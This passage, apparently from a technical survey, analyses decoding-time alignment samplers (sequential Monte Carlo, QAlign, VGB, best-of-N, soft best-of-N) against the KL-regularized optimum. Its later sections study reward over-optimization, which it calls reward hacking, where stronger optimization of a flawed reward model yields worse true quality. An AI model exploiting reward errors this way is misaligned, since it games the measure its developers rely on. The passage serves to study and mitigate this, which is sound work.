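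Suppose rewards under the reference model are roughly normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and the best response scores five points. Then Z ≈ exp(1/(2β²)), and rejection sampling needs about exp(5/β − 1/(2β²)) draws on average. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 increases the optimal policy's gain in average reward over the reference model from half a point to two points, but it also increases the expected number of draws from about 11 to about 3,000.

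Developers often don't know r_max, or replace it with a lower threshold M to save time. The sampler then keeps every response that scores above M, which makes it exact for the capped reward min(r, M) instead of r. In the example at β = 0.5, setting M three points above the mean reward cuts the expected number of draws from about 3,000 to 60, while the average gain in reward falls only from 2 points to 1.84.

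### How value errors build up with length

Accepting or rejecting each token separately takes much less compute, but it relies on the values of unfinished text. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example where small errors in these values add up. The reference model writes H tokens, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the target distribution excludes any response that contains c. The exact value is the same after a as after b, but the estimated value is too high by a factor of 1 + ε after every a.

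With ε = 0.1, plain guidance chooses the token "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 tokens, it produces about 5,240 a's, while the target averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the two distributions barely overlap. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, is about 0.19 for 100 tokens and 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of one.

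### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds K responses side by side and shifts its effort towards the promising ones. Write Ŵ(s) for an estimate of W(s), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. The sampler then works as follows:

1. Extend each of the K partial responses by one token, drawn from some policy q.
2. Give each extended response the weight [π_ref(a|s)/q(a|s)] × Ŵ(sa)/Ŵ(s).
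3. Draw K responses from the current set, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. Some responses are copied and others disappear.
4. Repeat until the responses end, using exp(r/β) instead of Ŵ in the weight of a finished response.
5. Return one of the K responses, chosen with probability proportional to its final weight.

If q is the guided policy, proportional to π_ref(a|s)Ŵ(sa), the weight simplifies to Σ_a π_ref(a|s)Ŵ(sa)/Ŵ(s). This is the local correction c(s), which plain guidance does not cancel and sequential Monte Carlo multiplies back in.

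In the restaurant example at β = 0.5, guidance by expected value produces responses that start with "Very" 59.7% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the optimum. The weights are 1.54 after "Quite" and 1.12 after "Very", so resampling favours "Quite". The share of responses that start with "Very" falls to 55.9% with two partial responses and to about 52.6% with ten.

The returned response follows the tilted optimum exactly only as the number of partial responses, K, goes to infinity. With finite K, inaccurate value estimates can eliminate a prefix that would have led to a high reward, and the final correction can't restore it. In October 2025, Rohatgi and colleagues wrote that these methods typically lack guarantees for a finite amount of computation. Returning one response requires K passes through the language model per token, although these passes can run in parallel.

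In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a network, called a twist function, to supply Ŵ. Their contrastive method raises the network's output on prefixes from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes from the distribution that the network currently implies. When exact samples from the target are unavailable, they run the sampler and weight its finished responses by the true reward. They chose a loss that penalises missing any part of the target, hoping that poor early values would not eliminate good prefixes.

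### Bounds on log Z as a test of closeness

Knowing log Z makes it possible to measure how far a policy π is from the tilted optimum π*. By the shortfall identity, KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − J(π)/β, where J(π) is the policy's objective value, which can be estimated from the policy's samples. The sampler of Zhao and colleagues gives upper and lower bounds on log Z.

Averaging the K weights at each step and multiplying these averages gives an estimate Ẑ, whose mean is exactly Z for any K and any positive values. Because the logarithm is concave, the mean of log Ẑ is a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues get an upper bound by placing one exact sample from the target among the K responses and keeping it through every resampling step, which makes the mean of log Ẑ at least log Z. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows. At a given K, the gap between them is at least the sum of the two KL divergences,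 one in each direction, between the sampler's output and the target.

The simplest case uses a single response from the reference model, so Ẑ is exp(r/β). In the three-response example at β = 1, the true log Z is 0.559. The lower bound is the mean reward under the reference model, 0.35, and the upper bound is the mean reward under the optimum, 0.811. The gap between the bounds is 0.461, which in this case equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.209 and 0.252.

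The upper bound requires an exact sample, which is hardest to obtain when the tilt is strong, which is also when the test would be most useful. The lower bound alone is weaker evidence because it can be far too low if the sampler misses rare high-reward responses.

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The target was the model's distribution restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one such story. Reweighting samples from the unguided model generally found none, while resampling with the learned twists eventually gave tight bounds. Drawing tokens from the guided policy gave tight bounds with a K orders of magnitude smaller, and adding resampling made no visible difference.

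They also used log Z to measure individual policies. The next table gives KL divergences in nats, first from the policy to the target and then from the target to the policy. The first three rows use guidance without resampling. The last two rows use training that changed the model's weights. PPO minimises the first divergence, and distributional policy gradient minimises the second. The review task used GPT2-Medium and a classifier for one-star reviews. In the infilling task, the model had to write 15 tokens that lead into a given ending.

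| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Twists trained on the soft Bellman recursion | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

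All three guided methods are designed to learn the correct quantity on these tasks, so the differences in their results come from how well they learned it. On the first two tasks, the contrastive twists were about as close to the target as trained policies, or closer. On infilling, every method was far from the target.

The second divergence, the KL from the target to the policy, can also be used to estimate how many samples a correction would need, since reweighting takes roughly exp(KL) draws. For the contrastive twists, that is about 3 draws for toxic stories and about 7,000 for infilling.

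### Rewriting part of a response

Markov chain methods start with a complete response and change it repeatedly. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, present QAlign, which repeats three steps:

1. Choose a position in the current response y uniformly at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the reference model write a new ending, which gives y′.
3. Replace y with y′ with probability min{1, exp([r(y′) − r(y)]/β) × |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the length of y.

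This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which compares the target probabilities of the two responses and the chances of proposing each from the other. Here the reference model's probabilities cancel because the same model generated both endings, and Z cancels because it appears in both target probabilities. The length ratio remains because a longer response has more positions to choose from.

QAlign requires only a reward for finished responses and a model that can continue a given text. It doesn't require a value function or token probabilities, so it could work through a commercial API. When the current and proposed responses are the same length, the chain always accepts a proposal with a higher reward and, at β = 0.5, accepts 13.5% of proposals whose reward is one point lower.

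The rule leaves the tilted optimum unchanged, so a chain that starts there stays there. Lu cautions that this property alone does not make a chain converge from another starting point. QAlign converges because it sometimes rewrites the whole response, so it can reach any response the reference model can produce. But Faria and Smith give no bound on the number of steps this takes. In a 300-token response, only one step in 30 changes anything in the first ten tokens, and the new response is then compared with one that the chain may already have improved many times. With a strong tilt, the chain may therefore very rarely accept changes to those early tokens.

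Each step generates half a response on average, so a chain of 1,024 responses needs about half as many tokens as 1,024 independent samples. However, the steps must run one after another, while independent samples can run in parallel.

In their broader test, Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from 2024. They generated 1,024 responses per question and took the most common answer or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 67.1%, compared with 62.3% for simple voting over independent samples and 59.2% for voting with each sample weighted by exp(r/β), which targets the same tilted optimum.

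About two thirds of QAlign's lead over weighted voting comes from one benchmark, the instruction-following test IFEval, where QAlign scored 75.4% and weighted voting scored 49.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead was 3.3 points. These results do not measure how close the chain came to the optimum, because voting can improve accuracy even when the samples are inexact. Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals, a value that suits the sampler but may not be the penalty a developer wants.

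### Backtracking from value errors

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a guided decoder, VGB, that can delete its latest token as well as add a new one. At a prefix s, it chooses between these moves:

- add token a, with weight π_ref(a|s)Ŵ(sa)
- delete the last token of s, with weight Ŵ(s)

It also stays where it is half the time, a technical device that ensures convergence. On a finished response, Ŵ is the true exp(r/β).

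VGB is a random walk on a tree that connects each prefix to its one-token extensions. The connection between s and sa has weight π_ref(sa|x)Ŵ(sa), and the walk picks each connection from its current point with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, it visits each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's connections. A finished response y has only one connection, with weight π_ref(y|x)exp(r/β), so the walk visits finished responses in exactly the proportions of the tilted optimum, whatever the values of unfinished text.

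When VGB moves from a prefix inside the tree, it deletes a token with probability 1/(1 + c(s)), where c(s) is again the local correction. With exact values, c(s) is one, so VGB moves forwards and backwards equally often. It backtracks more when the value of a prefix is too high compared with the values of its extensions. In the earlier example, where the values arrive one token late, VGB backtracks 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% of the time after a 1, so it uses the delayed information that plain guidance does not use.

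Inexact values affect only the running time. If every value is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value, VGB needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps to come close to the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. The walk may stop on an unfinished response and have to start again. These restarts raise the total to about H³, but a modified walk brings it back to H². For a 300-token response, H² is 90,000, compared with 300 steps for plain guidance. Treating blocks of text as single steps reduces H but makes each step take more computation.

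Learned values rarely meet such a strict condition. A second theorem requires them to be accurate only on average over prefixes drawn from the optimum, but the number of steps then grows as H⁵. The guarantee is also weaker, because it ensures only that the sampler gives most of the optimum's typical responses a probability not too much smaller than the optimum does.

The experiments are small, and they stop the walk at the first finished response, which saves time but can bias the output. On the a, b, c task with learned values, VGB came closer to the target than plain guidance, and its advantage grew with length. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92.2 to 69.8, with standard errors of about 7 and 8, but the share of distinct test cases hardly changed. When the same model wrote sentences without the letter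 "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from ordinary constrained decoding. Most of these gains came with extra computation.

### Rejecting one segment at a time

Segment-level rejection gives up exactness for speed. CARDS, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, lets the reference model write until the entropy of its next-token distribution passes a threshold, a sign that a new unit of meaning is about to begin. It then scores the text so far with an ordinary reward model and keeps the new segment with probability

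min{1, exp([r(prefix) − M]/β)}

The threshold M rises steadily from near the prompt's own score to a target reward.

CARDS samples only approximately from the tilted optimum, for two reasons. Its threshold caps the reward, as in ordinary rejection sampling, and it uses the reward model's score for a prefix in place of the soft value. Li and colleagues argue that this score approximates the expected value under the reference when segments end at natural boundaries. In their tests, the reward model scored such segments more accurately than fixed-length ones. But even a perfect expected value would not make the method exact, and CARDS never uses the final reward to correct earlier choices.

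CARDS took 76 minutes to generate 100 responses with LLaMA-7B, compared with 235 for best-of-20 and 239 for ARGS. With Mistral-7B, it took 48 minutes, compared with 237 for best-of-20.

The gains in quality are harder to judge. On HH-RLHF with Mistral-7B, CARDS received a reward-model score of 12.49, compared with 7.61 for best-of-20, but its average GPT-4 score was only slightly higher, at 7.65 compared with 7.45. Much of the gain in reward may reflect errors in the reward model, which also guided the decoding.

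*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb et al., 2025) uses short, fixed-size segments instead. Across six models, it improved win rates by up to 14.9 percentage points over supervised fine-tuning and up to 4.3 points over DPO, and was competitive with best-of-N.

### Learned acceptance thresholds

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps learned soft values but reduces the number of draws that rejection sampling needs at each step. A sampler with one fixed threshold has to set it to the highest reward possible for any prefix. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and β = 0.1, but every likely continuation of a prefix has a soft value near −0.5. The acceptance probability is then about exp(−15), so a single step takes over three million draws on average, even though the likely continuations barely differ in value.

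The method trains a second function, the baseline, to predict a threshold for each prefix. The next candidate's soft value should exceed this threshold with probability at most δ. A smaller δ gives more accurate samples but needs more draws.

The paper bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output and exact stepwise sampling with the same learned values. The bound is proportional to δ, with factors that depend on how well the baseline fits. It covers the error that the thresholds add, but not the error in the values. A separate bound covers the value error, but it includes a factor of exp(2B)/2, where B is the largest absolute reward divided by β. In the example above, this factor is about 240 million, so the bound is useful only if the values are almost perfect.

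On a two-dimensional test distribution, the method needed a seventh as many model calls as best-of-N, and roughly a twelfth as many as rejection sampling, to raise rewards by about the same amount. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, it matched best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer calls when the prompt was fixed.

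## Best-of-N sampling and the effect of reward errors

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no value function or token probabilities, and N is its only setting. Although the procedure does not use β or the KL divergence, its output distribution is often close to the tilted optimum for some β. How much this helps depends on how accurate the reward is, because a method that optimizes a flawed reward more effectively can return worse responses.

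### The best-of-N distribution

Let F(y) be the probability that a response from the reference model has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. All N draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two responses have the same reward, the difference is the probability that best-of-N returns y:

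π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula. When every single response is very unlikely, it reduces to the form that Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, use:

π_N(y|x) ≈ N F(y)^(N−1) π_ref(y|x)

Best-of-N sampling, like the tilted optimum, multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. But this factor depends on the reward's rank, F(y), not its size. At N = 4, a response with the median reward gets a factor of 0.5 and the top response gets a factor of 4, whether the top reward is one point above the median or a hundred.

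The KL divergence follows from the ranks alone. The rank u of a response from the reference model is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of N ranks has density N u^(N−1). Under this density, the average of log u is −1/N, so

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = log N + (N − 1) E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

The win rate is the probability that the best-of-N response scores higher than one new response from the reference model. Each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, and N of them are best-of-N candidates, so the win rate is N/(N + 1).

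The next table adds the average gain in reward when rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The last column gives √(2 KL), the tilted optimum's gain for these rewards at the same KL divergence.

| N | KL, nats | Win rate | Gain, best-of-N | Gain, tilted optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
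| 50 | 2.93 | 98.0% | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-N gets 91% to 94% of the attainable gain in these cases. It does even better on win rate, which depends only on ranks. No policy with the KL divergence of best-of-4 can win more than 80.4% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-N with a sampler that keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed reward threshold. If a response from the reference model passes with probability w, this sampler needs 1/w draws on average, its KL divergence is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. With an average of four draws, it wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but its KL divergence is 1.39 nats rather than 0.64. If the threshold is lowered until the KL divergence is also 0.64 nats, its win rate falls to 73.5%. The threshold sampler therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-N for the same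 average number of draws, but a lower one for the same KL divergence.

### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers have treated log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N), so its KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2.93 nats at N = 50 and keeps growing with N.

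The formula fails when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the N draws. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For N = 50 and δ = one in a million, that is 0.005 nats, so the formula is safe for most long answers. But it can be loose for short factual answers, as it already was at about N = 20 when Gemma 9B was asked "What is the capital of France?"

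They also propose an estimator that uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-N returned:

(1 − ε)^N [log N + (N − 1) log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + [1 − (1 − ε)^N] log( [1 − (1 − ε)^N]/ε )

The estimator never exceeds the formula. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL divergence. Published reward–KL curves that use the formula place best-of-N too far to the right, which makes it look less efficient than it is.

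### How far best-of-N is from the tilted optimum

In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.240, B with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.7⁴ = 0.574, and C with probability 0.185. Its expected reward is 0.945 and its KL divergence is 0.464 nats. The tilted optimum with the same divergence has a β of about 0.76. It returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and its expected reward is 0.994.

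Best-of-4 returns C less often because it doesn't account for the size of C's lead. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return it 18.5% of the time. The KL formula also distorts the comparison in this example. It gives 0.636 nats, and the tilted optimum at that divergence has an expected reward of 1.116, so best-of-4 appears to lose 0.17 points of reward when it actually loses 0.05. The new estimator averages 0.55 nats here, about halfway between the formula's value and the true value.

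Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a small loss of reward implies a small distance from the optimum. If a policy has no more KL divergence from the reference model than the tilted optimum does, and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum's, then

KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ ε/β

The shortfall identity implies that best-of-4, which has a loss of 0.049 at β = 0.76, diverges from the optimum by 0.064 nats.

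They then show that best-of-N approaches the optimum for long responses if the model draws each of the T tokens independently from one fixed distribution and the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. Both assumptions are strong. Under them, the total reward depends only on how often each token appears. The probability that a response has a given set of token frequencies is roughly exp(−T × KL), where KL is the divergence between those frequencies and the model's own. With N = exp(Tδ) draws, best-of-N can therefore find frequencies up to about δ nats away, and it picks the best of these. The tilted optimum with a total divergence of Tδ favours the same frequencies.

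Under the theorem, the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by T, goes to zero. The total divergence may still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. The number of draws also grows exponentially with the length. A shift of 0.1 nats per token needs about 22,000 draws for 100 tokens and about 10 trillion for 300.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) removed the assumption that tokens are independent. Each token can depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring stretches of text. The same limit holds with the same exponential number of draws. This kind of reward can penalise local repetition, for example, but it can't represent whether a long argument reaches the right answer.

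For responses of a single token, they also determine when the two distributions are identical at a finite N of two or more. This happens exactly when the amount by which the reward falls short of its maximum follows an exponential distribution. If the mean shortfall is μ, then F(y) is exp((r − r_max)/μ), and raising it to the power N − 1 gives the exponential tilt for

β = μ/(N − 1)

The match is exact only for continuous rewards, but it is nearly exact for discrete rewards with many values. With 100 equally likely responses and N = 10, the divergence between the two distributions is about 0.00002 nats. Yang and colleagues ran numerical tests with randomly generated distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, they found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000.

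### Soft best-of-N

A developer who wants a particular β can keep the N draws and change the final choice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes picking response y_i from the N draws with probability

exp(r(x,y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

As β goes to zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows it returns a random draw. For a fixed β, the output approaches the tilted optimum as N grows, with

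KL(π* ‖ π_{N,β}) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N)

Here CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/β) divided by its mean, both under the reference model. The guarantee for Q# contains the same quantity. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general.

For rewards between 0 and 1, CV² is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), which is 0.27 at β = 1 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats in the worst case therefore takes three draws at β = 1 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. The typical case can take far fewer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and the reference model is correct 5% of the time, CV² is 19 at β = 0.1, so about 180 draws are enough.

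In the three-response example, we can compute the result of four draws exactly:

| Method, four draws | Expected reward | KL, nats | Best reward at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-4, β = 1 | 0.612 | 0.090 | 0.613 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.250 | 0.809 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.945 | 0.464 | 0.994 |

With only four draws, soft best-of-N at β = 1 is almost on the best attainable reward–KL curve, and it moves away from the curve as β falls. However, it is not at the curve's point for β = 1, which is the tilted optimum, with a KL divergence of 0.252 nats. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for every N, soft best-of-N has a KL divergence from the reference model no larger than the tilted optimum's. Too few draws therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model than the chosen β implies.

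They also give a simple way to bound that distance. If p_i is the probability of picking the i-th draw, the average of Σ p_i log(N p_i) over many batches is an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-N. This bound exceeds the tilted optimum's divergence by less than log 2, and their numerical search suggests the largest excess is near 0.15. The calculation uses only the rewards, so a developer can monitor drift without access to the model's token probabilities.

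### What happens when the reward is wrong

All of these results measure success by the reward the sampler uses. Suppose the reward model is right about A and B but wrong about C, whose true reward is 0. Then the expected true reward of any policy is its probability of returning B.

| Policy | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| Tilted optimum, β = 1 | 0.811 | 0.389 |
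| Tilted optimum, β = 0.5 | 1.385 | 0.350 |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 0.5 | 0.794 | 0.467 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.945 | 0.574 |
| Best-of-50 | 1.923 | 0.077 |

At β = 0.5, soft best-of-N has a true reward of 0.467 with four draws, but this falls to the tilted optimum's 0.350 as the number of draws grows. The extra computation brings the sampler closer to its target but makes its responses worse. The tilted optimum's true reward peaks at 0.401, when β is about 0.76, while best-of-N's peaks at 0.617, when N = 6. Best-of-N does better here because the error is a very high score for a rare response, and best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank. Errors elsewhere in the distribution could remove this advantage.

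As 1/β rises, the expected true reward of the tilted optimum changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the reward model's score, taken over the responses that the optimum produces at that β. The expected true reward therefore starts to fall when this covariance becomes negative. A reward model's scores can agree well with human judgments on ordinary responses, which gives an early improvement, and still have a negative covariance with true quality among the responses the model scores highest. Developers call the resulting decline over-optimization or reward hacking.

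*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this decline by optimizing a proxy reward model and scoring the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. Per nat of KL divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize. The relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Two methods at the same KL divergence can therefore have exploited the reward model to different degrees.

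In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. We would expect this, because the penalty does not correct the proxy's errors.

For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with the curve

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at a value of d that is e times larger, so the whole gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also describes methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. With GPT-4 win rates as the measure of quality, it had half the error of a quadratic curve in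 the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the logarithm.

### Coverage and pessimism

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes average behaviour, while *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how badly best-of-N can fail when the reward model has a known root-mean-square error ε under the reference model. For a suitable N, the paper constructs a problem in which best-of-N earns at least about 0.17 ε√N less true reward than another policy.

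Reward scores can have a small average error and still be very wrong on rare responses. If the root-mean-square error is ε and 3 in every N responses have a wrong score, the error on each of those can be about √(N/3) times ε. N draws then include at least one such response more than 95% of the time, and best-of-N returns it if the error is in its favour. As N increases, the sampler can draw responses with rarer errors.

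Success also depends on coverage, which is how likely the reference model is to produce the truly best responses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) measures it as the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) under the policy π with the highest true reward. A lower value means better coverage. If the best policy always returns one response that the reference model writes with probability q, the value is 1/q. When coverage is poor, the N draws usually contain no good responses, so no way of choosing among them can compensate.

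Coverage concerns what a sampler can find, while a related quantity limits how much it can be misled. For any policy π, the average error of the reward under that policy satisfies

E_π |r − r_true| ≤ ε √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref))

where 1 + χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) under π. The KL divergence gives no comparable protection. Consider a policy that returns a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the square root above is about 10, so the reward could be ten times less accurate for this policy than for the reference model.

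Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, a method they call inference-time pessimism. For the objective E[r] − (λ/2)χ², the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max{0, 1 + (r(x,y) − ν)/λ}

with ν chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, which reduces the influence of a few very high scores. This policy is not the tilted optimum for any β in general. It solves a different problem, on the view that the KL-regularized objective is itself too permissive when the reward is unreliable.

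### Adjusting the caution to each prompt

The drawback of pessimism is that it also discounts high scores that are correct. Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, which chooses between exponential and linear weights separately for each prompt. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight for a draw is

[1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

The weight on a draw with reward r approaches exp(r/λ) as α approaches 1, and it equals 1 + r/λ at α = 2. At λ = 0.1, a draw with reward 1 gets 148 times the weight of a draw with reward 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

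The method sets α from the highest scores in the batch. It takes the top K draws, with K about √N, and computes the Hill estimate

κ = (1/K) Σ log[ (1 − r_{K+1}) / (1 − r_i) ]

where r_i is the i-th highest reward. A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, and the method then moves α towards 2. A small κ means that high scores are rare, and α stays near 1 so that the sampler can pick them out. The formula is α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ_0), with κ_0 set to the median κ over a set of prompts.

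Hsu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, MATH and college-level multiple-choice questions, using three reference models of two to seven billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 draws. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell, even though their reward-model scores kept rising. Pessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided it and reached higher peaks than pessimism. In some settings, though, it only matched the better of the two fixed rules, such as best-of-N for a Llama model on the multiple-choice questions.

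Two features of the method limit what these results establish. First, κ is computed entirely from the reward model's scores, so it can't be used to check whether the high scores are correct. Second, the published weights omit the constant ν. At α = 2, they are the exact χ² solution for a penalty of λ plus the mean reward, so the penalty is substantial even when λ is tiny. If the pessimistic baseline used the same weights, this may partly explain why it stopped improving so early. The Hill estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 draws.

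### Tuning and reshaping the reward

The simplest remedy is to limit optimization by choosing N or β on held-out prompts, using a measure of quality that the sampler does not optimize. In the three-response example, this would select N = 6. This requires a trustworthy measure for a limited number of prompts. A single setting can also be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tune β in this way and also change the reward. They first argue that the KL penalty preserves the reference model's biases. Suppose the model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values them at 1 and 2 respectively. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Raising the difference in reward from 1 to 3 lowers this to 31%. With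 only two responses, though, this change has the same effect as keeping the original reward and lowering β to one third.

The method becomes distinct when there are more responses. Wang and colleagues look for the reward between 0 and B whose tilted optimum is best for the user. This reward is B for responses that the user values above a threshold m and 0 for those below it. The right m equals the user's average value under the resulting policy. They estimate m from a few samples of the reference model and, in practice, replace the sharp step with a smooth one.

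For the three-response example with B = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.887, so responses B and C both get reward 2. The resulting policy has an expected reward of 0.887 at 0.45 nats, compared with 0.983 for the tilted optimum of the original reward at the same divergence. If the reward is right, no policy can beat the tilted optimum at equal divergence. But if C's high score is an error, the threshold policy has a true reward of 0.633, while no tilted optimum of the original reward exceeds 0.401. The threshold helps in that case because it gives all responses that pass it the same reward, however high they score.

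Wang and colleagues applied the smooth version to ARGS and controlled decoding. For controlled decoding, they reshaped the rewards before training the prefix scorer, so generation takes no longer. The table gives average rewards on HH-RLHF and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit-style prompts.

| Model and prompts | Unguided | ARGS | ARGS, reshaped | Controlled decoding | Controlled decoding, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
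| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | – | – |

Controlled decoding did not improve on the unguided Llama model even with the original reward, so it was left out of the Llama comparison. GPT-4 rated the reshaped version at least as good as the original in 59% to 75% of comparisons, averaging 67%. Ties count in its favour, so the lower end of that range is weak evidence of an improvement.

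The form of the threshold mattered. For controlled decoding on SHP, the average was 3.10 with the original reward, 2.96 with the reward capped at B, 3.18 with the smooth step placed at the mean reward of the samples, and 3.37 with the step at the estimated threshold. All versions used the β that worked best for the original reward. Reshaping also changes the scale of the reward, so some of the gain may come from stronger guidance at the same nominal β. Comparing the versions at equal KL divergence would separate this from the effect of the threshold.

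## How guided decoding compares with trained policies and best-of-N

Two measurements would show how closely a guided decoder solves the RLHF objective. The first compares its expected reward with that of the tilted optimum at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The second is its KL divergence from the tilted optimum, which determines how far it falls short of the objective's maximum. Zhao and colleagues measured this divergence on small models and found that learned guidance came about as close to the optimum as PPO, or closer, on two of three tasks. Most other papers compare average rewards or ask a judge model which response is better, and neither method measures how closely the decoder solves the objective.

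### Why equal reward is not enough

In the three-response example, the tilted optimum at β = 1 has an expected reward of 0.811 and a KL divergence of 0.25 nats. A policy that returns C 40.6% of the time and A otherwise has the same expected reward, so average reward can't distinguish the two. But the second policy's KL divergence is 0.75 nats, which lowers its objective value to 0.06, far below the unguided reference model's 0.35.

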